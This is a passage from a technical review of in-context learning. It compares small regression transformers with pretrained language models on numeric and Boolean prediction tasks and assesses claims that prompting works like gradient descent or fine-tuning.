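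With enough training data, the way numbers are split into tokens may stop affecting accuracy. *OmniPred* (2024) trained models to predict numerical results from text. When trained on a single task, models that used one token for all the significant digits had an error of 0.73, compared with 0.21 for models that used a separate token for each digit. When trained on many tasks, both had an error of 0.15.

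Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-ICL*, came closest to giving a language model the input format of a synthetic testbed. They encoded each ten-digit number as a single vector and trained a small added network to convert it into a form that four pretrained models could use, keeping the models' own weights fixed. Given examples of the function √x·√y in the prompt, the models made smaller errors with these vectors than with ordinary digits. Some of the gain may come from the added network's earlier training on reconstructing and adding numbers. Still, the result suggests that tests with ordinary text understate how well pretrained models can learn a numerical function from examples.

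### Prior knowledge

The researcher chooses a regression transformer's prior knowledge. If the weights of the linear functions come from a Gaussian centred on zero, the best prediction before the first example is zero. A language model gets its prior knowledge from its training text, and nobody has a full description of that knowledge.

Knowledge from pretraining can even override the prompt. Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every example of one class from a table, put the rest in the prompt and asked Claude to classify the removed rows. A method that learns only from the prompt cannot give the missing label, and all eight standard methods scored zero. Claude recovered the original labels almost perfectly on two well-known datasets, of iris flowers and breast tumours, so it must have learned them in training. On such data, high accuracy after a few demonstrations is weak evidence of in-context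 learning.

When labels are ordinary words, a language model has prior knowledge about them even if the examples are new. Lee and colleagues gave their TinyStories models pairs of sentences such as "Lilly played with her friends. Lilly is happy." A few demonstrations raised accuracy, which then levelled off. They attribute the gain to the models learning that the answer had to be "happy" or "sad", not which situations go with which word. When they swapped the two words throughout the prompt, most of the models failed. This conflict doesn't arise in a regression transformer, because its outputs have no meaning outside the prompt.

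### Scale and architecture

The regression model in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* has only two layers and 51,717 weights. Theoretical work simplifies further, often by replacing standard attention with linear attention and leaving out the MLPs, the layers that process each position separately. *Context Collapse* (2026) and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) both use linear attention.

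To see what this changes, let sⱼ be the score for how well an earlier position j matches the current one, and vⱼ the information stored there. The two kinds of attention compute

standard: Σⱼ vⱼ · exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

linear: Σⱼ vⱼ · sⱼ

Standard attention, called softmax attention, computes a weighted average, while linear attention computes a sum of products, like the gradient-descent step in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. For example, a prompt might contain the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3. If each demonstration's output is the stored information and its input times the query is the score, linear attention gives 2·3 + 4·6 = 30, which a step size of 1/5 turns into 6, the right answer. Softmax attention gives about 3.9, and it can't exceed 4, the largest output in the prompt, unless other parts of the model process the result further. Linear attention therefore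 makes gradient descent unusually easy to implement.

Depth can also change the result. When Wibisono and Wang mixed sequences that repeat their first token with others that repeat their second, a one-layer transformer was right about half the time, while a five-layer one was right 97% of the time. Akyürek and colleagues had found earlier that their regression transformers resembled different algorithms depending on the number of layers.

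Attention may not be necessary for these tasks. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) reports that networks made only of MLPs come close to the best possible regression error with enough compute, though they do worse than transformers on long prompts. All 13 architectures that Lee and colleagues tested also learned regression from the prompt. Good regression scores are therefore weak evidence that a model uses any particular mechanism involving attention heads.

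Smaller design choices can also change the results. Lee and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer, one modelled on GPT-2 and one on LLaMA 2, on character-labelling sequences like those of Chan and colleagues. When half the training sequences repeated the query's class (an example of the "burstiness" found in natural text), the LLaMA-style models strongly favoured the prompt over memorised labels, but the GPT-style models did not. Lee and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how each encodes position.

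### Which differences change the conclusions

Researchers usually defend these simplifications by saying that a model system is meant to be simple. *Context Collapse* chose linear regression as a "controlled and analytically tractable" setting. Shen and colleagues accept a restricted set of tasks as reasonable for analysis, but object to using the term "in-context learning" for both synthetic setups and language pretraining without discussing the differences. The defence is quite strong. Wibisono and Wang could trace a model's failure to one misplaced token in their artificial sequences, which nobody could have done with a collection of web pages.

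The defence is strongest for claims about what a transformer can do, or about how one feature of training affects the outcome. It is weaker for claims that a language model uses the same algorithm, because studies have shown that several of the simplified features affect the results. In small models, these include the position of related words, the number of layers and the type of attention. In pretrained models, number format can change arithmetic scores by more than 20 percentage points, and memorised labels can be mistaken for learning from the prompt.

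The effect of the objective is still mostly conjecture, because Lee and colleagues changed the data and model size along with it. A cleaner test would be to train models on identical sequences and vary only which tokens count towards the loss, much as Şahin and colleagues did when they excluded the tokens that a model could copy. The effect of scale is also uncertain, since the studies that varied depth used small transformers trained on artificial tasks.

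## How well pretrained models do numeric regression from examples

The simplest way to compare a language model with a regression transformer is to give it the same kind of problem as text. The prompt lists inputs with their outputs and ends with a new input. A short one could look like this (the numbers are invented):

```
Feature 0: -2.00
Output: -80.00

Feature 0: 0.50
Output: 20.00

Feature 0: 1.20
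Output:
```

Each output is 40 times its input, so the correct answer is 48.00. *From Words to Numbers* reports a 2024 test in this format of twelve language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B. Each prompt contained 50 examples and an instruction to answer with only a number, so the model could not write out a calculation first.

### Accuracy on known functions

For the linear problems, the researchers drew inputs from a standard Gaussian and weights between 0 and 100, added no noise and rounded to two decimal places. In one set of problems, each input had three numbers but only one affected the output. Over 100 random datasets, Claude 3 Opus was off by 0.14 on average and linear regression by 0.12. GPT-4 was off by 2.26, gradient boosting by 2.58 and random forest by 5.32. The last two methods combine many decision trees. Always answering zero would give an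 error of about 40.

Claude 3 Opus could hardly have done better, because rounding the inputs accounts for nearly all of linear regression's error. Rounding moves an input by 0.0025 on average, which shifts the output by about 0.125 at the average weight of 50.

The non-linear problems included three standard test functions by the statistician Jerome Friedman. The second of these, Friedman #2, is

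y = √( x₁² + (x₂x₃ − 1/(x₂x₄))² )

For the inputs used, the fraction never exceeds 0.008, so y is practically the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides x₁ and x₂x₃. The average error was 6.4 for Claude 3 Opus and 32.8 for GPT-4, on outputs that averaged 374 in one of the datasets. The researchers also wrote five new formulas and generated data from neural networks with random weights. They ranked more than 40 methods on every problem, with 1 as the best rank:

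| Average rank | Linear | Friedman | New formulas | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.7 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 22.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31.8 | 28.7 | 32.8 | 40.5 |
| Linear regression | 1.2 | 16.0 | 25.8 | 10.0 |
| Linear regression with squares and products | 2.5 | 3.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Gradient boosting | 24.8 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 8.5 |
| Mean of the example outputs | 48.5 | 43.0 | 34.2 | 33.5 |

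Claude 3 Opus did well on every type of problem except the random networks, where Llama 2 did worse than always predicting the mean. But some of the baselines were weak. The conventional methods ran with default settings, and tree-based methods such as gradient boosting fit linear functions poorly because they predict in steps. On the linear problems, beating gradient boosting is therefore much weaker evidence of skill than coming close to linear regression.

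### Error curves, noise and scale

Garg and colleagues' transformer handled a harder linear problem, with 20 unknown weights and as few as 20 examples, whereas Claude 3 Opus had 50 examples for three weights. When five of ten input variables affected the output, Claude still beat the tree methods but did worse than methods better suited to linear data. When only three of the ten did, the tree methods also beat Claude.

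To see how quickly the models improve, the researchers added up each model's errors as they put more examples in the prompt, then checked whether a logarithmic, square-root or linear curve best fitted the running total. If the total grows like log n, where n is the number of examples, the error on the next example shrinks roughly like 1/n. If it grows like √n, the error shrinks roughly like 1/√n, and if it grows linearly, the model is not improving. For Claude 3 Opus, the logarithmic curve fitted best on three of seven problems, the square-root curve on three and the linear curve on one. For Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, the linear curve fitted best on six of the seven.

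These categories are too coarse to show whether a language model follows the least-squares curve, as Garg and colleagues' transformer did. Without noise, the running total of error for least squares should level off once there are as many examples as unknowns. But on both linear problems, the best of the three fits for linear regression was also the logarithm, which never levels off.

GPT-4 kept improving as it was given more examples, up to 500. Across five non-linear problems and prompts of at least 20 examples, it beat random forest in 92% of comparisons, gradient boosting in 51%, and linear regression with squared and product terms in 40%.

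None of those problems had noise. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, made the noise as strong as the signal. They drew random functions of one to four inputs from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, and gave up to 49 examples to Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. For comparison they used Gaussian process regression, a method that exploits how smooth the functions tend to be. As the number of examples grew, the models' errors generally approached that method's error. The two larger models did better than the smallest but about as well as each other, and the number of inputs made no noticeable difference. (Qwen 3 has an optional reasoning mode, and turning it on would change what such curves measure.)

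The models also did much better than nearest neighbour, but nearest neighbour is a weak baseline on this data. The function values and the noise each had a variance of 0.001, so always answering zero, the average output, has an expected squared error of 0.002. Copying the output of the nearest example can do no better, because even if the function has the same value at both points, the two outputs carry separate noise, whose variances add up to 0.002. A model that knew the function exactly would still have an expected squared error of 0.001. Its expected absolute error would be about 0.025, compared with 0.036 for always answering zero, so there was not much room for improvement.

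Changes in input scale may reduce accuracy less in language models than in the regression transformer, whose error rose sharply when inputs were three times as large as in training. Claude 3 Opus predicted well on the Friedman #2 prompts, which mix inputs between 0 and 1 with inputs of up to about 1,760. But this is not a controlled comparison, because the range of numerical tables in Claude's training text is unknown.

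### Boolean functions

Giving language models and small transformers the same task is easier when the inputs are bits, because the two then receive the data in more similar ways. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used functions that take a string of 0s and 1s and output 0 or 1. A conjunction, for example, might output 1 only if the second and seventh bits are 1 and the sixth is 0. A majority function outputs whichever value is more common among certain bits.

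Transformers were first trained on each type of function. With 28-bit inputs, the transformer trained on conjunctions always labelled the last of 70 inputs correctly, while nearest neighbour was right 81.3% of the time. For majority functions, the transformer labelled the last of 100 inputs correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.8% for nearest neighbour.

Pretrained language models fell far short of a much smaller transformer trained on the task. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 70B the same kinds of problem as text, with an instruction to act as a learning algorithm. All three matched or beat nearest neighbour on problems with up to seven bits. With 15 bits, GPT-4 did best but was only slightly ahead of nearest neighbour. These are 2023 models, so the size of the gap is out of date.

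Memorised answers are unlikely to explain even the language models' more modest scores. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that there are 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of seven bits. Only 3⁷, or 2,187, conjunctions are possible, because each bit must be 1, must be 0 or does not matter, but the model still has to work out from the examples which one produced them.

In a second experiment, the researchers froze GPT-2's weights and trained only small networks that converted the bits into its input vectors and its final vectors into answers. On conjunctions, this system did better than nearest neighbour and much better than the same system with random weights in place of GPT-2's, but worse than a fully trained transformer. It was almost perfect when the labels in the prompt followed the nearest-neighbour rule. Some of GPT-2's attention heads attended to the label of the most similar earlier input,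 so language pretraining had produced components that suit this rule.

Small transformers also have weaknesses that would make good tests of transfer. They struggle with parity, where the output depends on whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. With two relevant bits out of ten, the trained transformer was right only 53.7% of the time after 139 examples, while an ordinary neural network trained on the same examples was always right. A transformer trained only on random examples also could not take advantage of a "teaching sequence", a short list of examples that fits only one function of the given type. One trained on both random examples and teaching sequences learned a separate procedure for each and used the right one. Bhattamishra and colleagues leave open whether language models can exploit teaching sequences.

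### Memorised formulas and familiar quantities

Memorization is a more serious concern with Friedman's functions, because they are well known and may appear in training text. The 2024 regression tests included several checks for this. Telling GPT-4 and two Claude models which Friedman function had produced the data did not significantly change their errors. Falcon 40B, whose training data is public, beat both tree methods on one-variable linear problems. On one of the new formulas created for the tests, a rising line with waves added to it, eight of the ten best methods were language models.

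Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) object in *Learning vs Retrieval* that such formulas are close to common expressions, in this case a straight line. That cannot be the whole explanation. If a straight line were close enough, linear regression would also have done well, but DBRX, an open model from Databricks, beat it and every other conventional method on this formula.

Nafar and colleagues separated learning from recall by changing the prompt. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B on three real datasets covering graduate admissions for Indian students, US insurance costs and used-car prices. The models received 10, 30 or 100 examples with up to three inputs each and had to answer with only a number. One version of the prompt named the quantities, another called them "Feature" and "Output", and a third kept the names but replaced the example outputs with random numbers.

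Predictions were worst when the outputs in the examples were random, and adding more of these examples made them worse. The models were therefore using the outputs in the prompt as well as recalling facts. Feature names helped most with only ten examples, when models given the names generally beat ridge regression and random forest. With 100 examples, all the methods performed about equally well. Replacing the names with unrelated ones, such as "Married" for "Smoker Status", gave the same results as hiding them.

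Nafar and colleagues also suspect that the models recognised some of the numbers. Even when the names were hidden, extra inputs improved the predictions by amounts that did not match how informative those inputs were. This did not happen with the admissions data, which the researchers consider the least likely to have been in the training text. But its inputs are grades and test scores that rise and fall together, so a second or third one adds little anyway.

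Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, ran a larger comparison with newer models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They turned off extended reasoning, web search and other tools. A model that can run code could call a regression routine, and its score would then measure programming. Their 20 scientific datasets had 4 to 30 inputs, and six of them came out after all five models had finished training.

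They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always answering with the mean of the test outputs and negative for anything worse. The medians were:

| Examples | Language models, names shown | Language models, names hidden | Three best conventional methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.335 | −13.4 | |
| 5 | 0.346 | 0.003 | −0.081 |
| 100 | 0.865 | about 0.825 | 0.846 |

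With five examples, about 80% of the language models' advantage over the conventional methods came from the column names. This gain almost disappeared when Ma and colleagues attached the names to the wrong columns, so it depended on the names correctly identifying what each number measured. On the six newest datasets, the language models still performed about as well as the conventional methods at 100 examples, so memorised data alone is unlikely to explain their scores. Allowing the models up to about 2,000 tokens of reasoning did not substantially improve their results with five examples.

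One of the conventional methods, TabPFN, is a transformer trained on synthetic tables to predict from the examples it receives, much like a large version of Garg and colleagues' model. When the names were hidden, leaving only the numbers, the language models did about as well as TabPFN with five or ten examples but worse with 25 or more.

### Expectations before the first example

Training fixes what a regression transformer predicts before it sees any examples, but a language model's starting predictions can change within a single prompt. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) showed this with GPT-3 in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*. They presented up to five tasks in a row, each with five points from a different noisy line. Because GPT-3 strongly tended to predict rising lines with positive outputs, they used falling lines with slopes around −2 and intercepts around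 −100.

Before each new task, GPT-3 predicted outputs for 20 evenly spaced inputs, and each prediction was added to the prompt as if it were data. The predictions formed rising lines at first, falling lines after two tasks, and lines with intercepts near −100 after three. GPT-3's errors on new tasks also shrank.

Even on the first task, GPT-3 matched or slightly beat Bayesian linear regression, which combines the examples with a starting assumption about the line. But this version was easy to beat because it assumed an intercept near zero, about 100 away from the true value. On 42 real datasets, earlier tasks helped mostly by improving the first guess. Coda-Forno and colleagues had scaled all outputs to between −1 and 1, and GPT-3 could learn that range from the earlier tasks. GPT-4 behaved the same way, with slightly larger errors.

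Ma and colleagues measured how far examples can override what a model already knows. They used 25 textbook formulas with two inputs, such as the one for how far a loaded beam bends. Doubling a beam's width halves the bending, while doubling its depth cuts it to an eighth. The two inputs were equal in every example, so only their names distinguished them. The queries had unequal inputs, and 79% of the predictions were closer to the result with the inputs in the roles matching their names than to the result with those roles swapped. When the researchers swapped the names, the predicted roles usually swapped too.

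They then replaced some examples with ones that contradicted the names. A score of +1 means the predictions follow the original formula, and −1 means they follow the reversed one. The names still had a strong influence when all five examples contradicted them. The median score was then −0.24, compared with −0.86 when the inputs had no names.

A simple Bayesian rule describes this well. After k contradicting examples, it gives the original formula a probability of

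1 / (1 + e^−(a − kb))

where a is the initial confidence that comes from the names and b is the weight of each contradicting example. With a = 3 and b = 1 (invented values), the probability is 95% at the start, 50% after three such examples and 12% after five. In prompts with 20 examples, Ma and colleagues fitted the rule to cases with up to five contradictions, and it predicted the results for 8 to 20 contradictions well for four of the five models. The exception was DeepSeek-V3.2, on which the names had very little influence.

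### What good predictions leave open

Language models can learn a numerical relation from the examples in a prompt. On small problems with little noise, the best models do this about as well as standard methods, but how they do it is much less clear.

Copying from similar examples does not explain the best results. The 2024 tests included 70 versions of nearest neighbour, which differed in how many neighbours they averaged and how they measured distance. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet beat all of them on every problem.

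Plain least squares does not fit all the evidence either, because its predictions do not depend on the order of the examples. Nafar and colleagues found that sorting the examples by output made predictions less accurate, especially with 100 examples. Ascending order pushed the predictions up and descending order pushed them down, as if the models were partly continuing the sequence. A model might still do something like least squares on shuffled examples, with an added tendency to continue the sequence.

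Other results fit too many algorithms to show which one the models use. When Ma and colleagues removed the names from their two-input formulas, the models typically treated both inputs alike. Suppose the examples show that the output is 3 whenever both inputs are 1, 6 whenever both are 2, and so on. The least-squares solution with the smallest weights gives each input a weight of 1.5. Gradient descent starting from zero gives the same weights, and ridge regression gives slightly smaller but still equal ones. The Bayesian rule also describes only the models' outputs, and Ma and colleagues say that finding out whether the models update this way internally would require studying their mechanisms.

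A model's own explanation is not a reliable guide to how it made a prediction. In one example from *From Words to Numbers*, Claude 3 Opus was allowed to explain its answer to a Friedman #2 problem. It wrote out a linear formula and gave the result as 436.60, close to the true output of 434.54. The formula actually gives more than 3,600, so the model did not get its prediction by evaluating that formula.

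A model may represent a quantity more precisely than its written answer suggests. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that language models often fail to say which of two numbers is larger when the two are within about 7% of each other and written in different notations. Probes trained on the models' internal states were much more accurate.

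## Whether pretrained models run gradient descent on their prompts

We cannot tell which algorithm a language model uses from the accuracy of its numerical predictions. Much of the debate has been about gradient descent, because a single simplified attention layer can carry out one step of it. That proves only that suitable weights exist, so researchers have looked for signs of gradient descent in the weights, outputs and internal states of pretrained models.

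### One attention layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, consider a linear model y = Wx. With one number in and one number out, its squared error on N demonstrations is

L(W) = 1/(2N) · Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

Starting from W₀, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) · Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

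and the prediction for a query x becomes W₀x + ΔW·x.

To get the same prediction from an attention layer, von Oswald and colleagues put each demonstration's input and output together at one position, as (xᵢ, yᵢ). The query's position holds (x, −W₀x), with the starting prediction in the output slot and its sign reversed. They then set the layer's weight matrices by hand:

- The two matrices that determine attention scores keep the input and delete the output, so the score between demonstration i and the query is xᵢ · x.
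- The value matrix turns each demonstration into its error, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ.
- The projection matrix multiplies the result by η/N.

Linear attention multiplies each error by its score and sums the products. After the projection, the sum is −ΔW·x. The layer adds this to the query's output slot, and negating the slot's value gives the prediction after one gradient step.

Take again the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, now with a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.4:

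| Demonstration | Error (0·x − y) | Score (x · 3) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | −4 | 6 | −24 |

The products add up to −30. Multiplying by 0.4/2 gives −6, and reversing the sign gives 6. Ordinary gradient descent gives ΔW = −0.2 · (−2·1 − 4·2) = 2, so the new weight is 2 and the prediction is 2·3 = 6. The attention layer reaches the same answer without storing the weight 2.

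The layer also updates the demonstrations by subtracting the new weight's prediction from each output. Here both outputs become 0, because a weight of 2 fits perfectly. With a step size of 0.2, they would become 1 and 2, and the prediction would be 3. A second layer would then take another step using these remaining errors, raising the prediction to 4.5.

A step size of 0.4 happens to be ideal for these two inputs. With the demonstrations (2, 4) and (4, 8), which lie on the same line, it would give a weight of 8 and a prediction of 24. A layer with a fixed step size therefore works well only when the inputs are roughly the right scale for that step size.

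Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single linear attention layers on random regression problems, with ten demonstrations and ten numbers per input. After correcting for an arbitrary scale factor, they found that the learned matrices closely matched the hand-built ones. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss, and the trained layer's error grew on larger inputs in the same way as gradient descent's. This is much stronger evidence than similar predictions alone, but it comes from single linear attention layers trained only on regression.

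In ordinary text, an input and its output occupy separate positions. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on prompts in that format, its loss matched that of one gradient step rather than two. Shortly before the loss fell, the first layer's result at each position began to depend strongly on the next position. They inferred that the first layer copies each output next to its input and the second takes the gradient step. Training worked only when the first layer used softmax attention. They hypothesised that language models learn from prompts through similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of the process.

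### Ridge regression, one example at a time

Akyürek and colleagues built their transformers from simple operations that a single layer can perform, such as copying numbers between positions and multiplying them. One construction takes a gradient step on a single demonstration. Another carries out ridge regression, which normally requires inverting a matrix. They avoided the inversion by using the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an existing inverse when a new example arrives.

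With one number per input, this means keeping running totals of xy and x², then dividing the first by the sum of the second and the penalty. If the penalty is 1, the weight after (1, 2) is 2/(1 + 1) = 1. After (2, 4) it is 10/(5 + 1), or about 1.67. The optimal penalty is the noise variance divided by the variance of the true weights, and their trained transformers appeared to use it.

However, the trained transformers probably did not use the constructed weights. For inputs of d numbers, the ridge construction needs internal vectors whose length grows with d², but trained models came close to ridge regression with vectors of 16 numbers when d was 8, and 32 when d was 16. The constructions also store quantities such as the least-squares weights linearly, whereas non-linear probes recovered those weights from the trained models better than linear probes did.

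### The claim that GPT does implicit fine-tuning

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) extended the gradient-descent idea to models pretrained on text. They proposed that prompting GPT with demonstrations has much the same effect as training it further on them (fine-tuning), which changes its weights.

Their argument begins by removing softmax from attention. The part of a head's output that comes from the demonstrations is then

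Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = (Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q

where q is the vector the head computes at the current position, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value vectors it computes at position i in the demonstrations. The bracket on the right is a matrix, so the demonstrations have the same effect as adding that matrix to the head's weights. Gradient descent also changes a linear layer by a sum of this form, in which each term multiplies an error signal by an input. Dai and colleagues therefore call the value vectors "meta-gradients".

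This step is weaker than it looks because the algebra works for any keys and values, including those of a model with random weights. Von Oswald and colleagues designed their layer so that its values are prediction errors, but the algebra does not show that GPT's values are errors, or which loss they would reduce.

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six text classification datasets. For each dataset, they chose up to 32 demonstrations. They either put these in the prompt or used them to fine-tune the matrices that compute keys and values, taking one step per demonstration in the order of the prompt. On the smaller model, average accuracy was 55% with neither method, 64% with fine-tuning and 75.5% with prompting.

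Prompting also gave the right answer on 86% of the queries that fine-tuning had corrected in the smaller model, and on 89% in the larger one. But a large overlap can arise simply because both methods are often right, and prompting was right on most queries. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, the overlap for the smaller model was 91.8%, slightly less than prompting's 92.7% accuracy on the whole dataset.

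Dai and colleagues also measured how prompting and fine-tuning each changed the output of every attention layer, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two changes. This is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The averages, which became the most disputed part of the evidence, were 0.19 and 0.23 for the two models, compared with almost exactly 0 for a random change.

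### Comparing the construction with real weights

Shen and colleagues based their sparsity objection on a version of von Oswald and colleagues' construction for LLaMA-7B, in which an input and an output would each take up 4,096 numbers. Each of the two score matrices would then have 8,192 rows and columns, and only 4,096 of its roughly 67 million entries would be nonzero. More than 99.99% of the entries would therefore have to be zero, a far higher share than Shen and colleagues measured in LLaMA-7B. The value matrix would be about 75% zeros.

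Apart from the problem that rotating the coordinates can hide sparsity, von Oswald and colleagues point out that only the products of certain matrices have to match the construction, so the individual matrices could be dense. A better test would use a property that does not change under rotation. For example, half of the singular values of the product of the two score matrices should be zero and the other half equal. (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions.)

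Shen and colleagues also examined checkpoints of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, from steps 310,000 to 380,000 of its pretraining. They found that the weights kept changing while accuracy with eight demonstrations stayed about the same, and concluded that in-context learning cannot depend on one exact set of weights. This is a fair objection to relying on a single construction, but many different sets of weights can implement the same gradient step, and some of the changes may have nothing to do with in-context learning.

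### The argument from order

The order of the demonstrations provides a test that does not depend on how a model stores its weights. Shen and colleagues' argument has three premises:

1. If in-context learning and gradient descent always give the same output, then reordering the demonstrations must change both outputs by the same amount.
2. Gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so reordering them changes nothing.
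3. Reordering the demonstrations changes a language model's output.

The first premise follows from their definition of equivalence. To test the third premise, they gave LLaMA-7B eight news stories labelled by topic, from the AGNews dataset, in ten different orders. The probabilities it assigned to the next token varied considerably with the order. The same happened with GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

The second premise is the weak one because it holds only if gradient descent uses all the examples at once. Online gradient descent updates the weight after each example, so its result can depend on their order. Suppose two examples have the same input but different outputs, (1, 2) and (1, 4), and each update moves the weight halfway to the value that fits the current example. Starting from 0, the weight goes to 1 and then 2.5. In the opposite order, it goes to 2 and stays there. A single step on the average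 error, with a step size of 0.5, gives 1.5 in either order.

This objection matters because Akyürek and colleagues' construction updates on one demonstration at a time, and Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the same way. Even von Oswald and colleagues' construction can become sensitive to order in a GPT-style model with several layers. In such a model, each demonstration can attend only to earlier ones, so its remaining error after the first layer depends on its position in the prompt.

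Shen and colleagues anticipated part of this by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which can both update on a few examples at a time. They found that prompting was still much more sensitive to the order of the examples than fine-tuning was. But they trained for 200 passes through the examples and measured sensitivity every 20 passes. The effect of order shrank as training went on, so these measurements do not show how sensitive a single pass would be, which is the relevant comparison for Dai and colleagues' claim. The argument from order rules out exact equivalence with gradient descent on all the examples at once, but not online updates or a gradient step combined with some other effect of position.

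### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

The most direct test was to prompt and fine-tune the same model with the same demonstrations. Shen and colleagues used LLaMA-7B with one, two, four or eight demonstrations from each of four datasets. They fine-tuned it for 200 passes at four learning rates, computing the loss only on the answers. They then gave the fine-tuned model the query alone and the original model the demonstrations and the query.

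They compared the ten most probable next tokens under each method. Prompting and fine-tuning shared fewer of these tokens than did two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. The gap persisted in a second measure that also compared the tokens' probabilities. Prompting was usually more accurate, and its accuracy rose faster with more demonstrations.

Fine-tuning needed far more examples to do well:

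| Dataset | Task | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | On 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | Name a news story's topic | 42% | 69% |
| CB | Judge whether a text supports a statement | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | Judge whether a review is positive | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | Judge whether one text implies another | 36% | 65% |

According to Shen and colleagues, fine-tuning on 512 examples gives scores comparable to prompting with only a few. They could not test prompting with 512 examples because that many would not fit in LLaMA-7B's context. They suggest that prompting may help the model recognise a task it has already learned, while fine-tuning on a few examples leads to overfitting.

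Some of fine-tuning's low scores may reflect how accuracy was measured. An answer counted as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. RTE has two labels, so a score of 36% is worse than guessing between them. The fine-tuned model may often have given the highest probability to a token that was not a label.

Token overlap is also hard to interpret. On AGNews, Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of the model with one another, such as one trained for 20 passes and another trained for 200 passes at a lower learning rate. Apart from versions saved early in training, most pairs had little overlap. Since two models trained by gradient descent can differ this much, a small overlap between fine-tuning and prompting shows only that prompting was not equivalent to any of the fine-tuning procedures they tried, not that it works by something other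 than gradient descent.

Shen and colleagues also tested the idea that gradient descent updates only a small implicit model inside the transformer. Nobody knows where such a model would be, and they could not try every subset of the weights, so they guessed and fine-tuned the value matrix of a single layer, either one of the last four or one near the middle. Again, the outputs did not match those from prompting.

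The guess had some basis, because von Oswald and colleagues' construction stores the starting weight W₀ in the value matrix, and Akyürek and colleagues used probes to find the least-squares weights in late layers. But the value matrix in the construction never changes. The layer updates the numbers at each position, which reduces a regression error on those numbers, not the next-token loss. Fine-tuning a value matrix on next-token loss is a different procedure, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a language model uses an implicit regression model.

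### Untrained models and the flow of information

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined the internal similarities that Dai and colleagues had reported and found two problems with the measurements.

The first comes from scaling the attention outputs to the same length before calculating their changes. Suppose the original output is (1, 0, 0), one method changes it to (1, √3, 0) and the other changes it to (1, 0, √3). The two changes are at right angles, so their similarity should be 0. After scaling every output to length 1, the changes become (−½, √3/2, 0) and (−½, 0, √3/2), whose similarity is ¼. Deutch and colleagues prove that large random changes can produce a similarity this large, which is higher than both averages that Dai and colleagues reported. When they repeated the experiment on the smaller model without this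 scaling, the average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

The second problem is that Dai and colleagues compared the attention scores after prompting with those after fine-tuning, although both sets started from the same values. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the scores instead.

They then applied the corrected measures to models that could not have learned anything from text. One had entirely random weights. Another kept the trained input and output embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and some scaling weights, but everything else was random. The averages over five datasets, calculated from their results, are:

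| Similarity between prompting and fine-tuning | Pretrained model | Random except embeddings and scaling | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention outputs | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Changes in attention scores | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A model with random weights has not learned to learn from examples, so its similarity cannot come from a learned form of gradient descent. The similarity in attention outputs is therefore no evidence for implicit fine-tuning. The evidence from attention scores is less clear, because the pretrained model had a higher average than either baseline but did not have the highest score on every dataset.

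Deutch and colleagues also found that information flows differently in in-context learning and fine-tuning. When a model processes a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient starts from the error at the final layer and passes backwards, so the update to an early layer depends on all the later ones. A single pass through the model cannot directly reproduce this dependence.

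They designed a version of gradient descent without that backward flow. It converts each layer's output into a prediction of the next token, measures the error of that prediction and updates only that layer. Over six datasets, this raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores. Both similarities were still low, and both fell on AGNews. The new method also made larger updates, which may account for some of the improvement.

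The term "gradient descent" means different things in these studies. Von Oswald and colleagues use it for changes to a simple function that the transformer represents while reading the prompt. A single layer can compute this gradient with a short formula, so information does not need to flow backward through the transformer. Dai and colleagues use the term for changes equivalent to fine-tuning the transformer itself. The results of Deutch and colleagues are strong evidence against Dai and colleagues' claim, but they leave von Oswald and colleagues' claim largely untested in language models.

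### Extracting an algorithm from hidden Markov sequences

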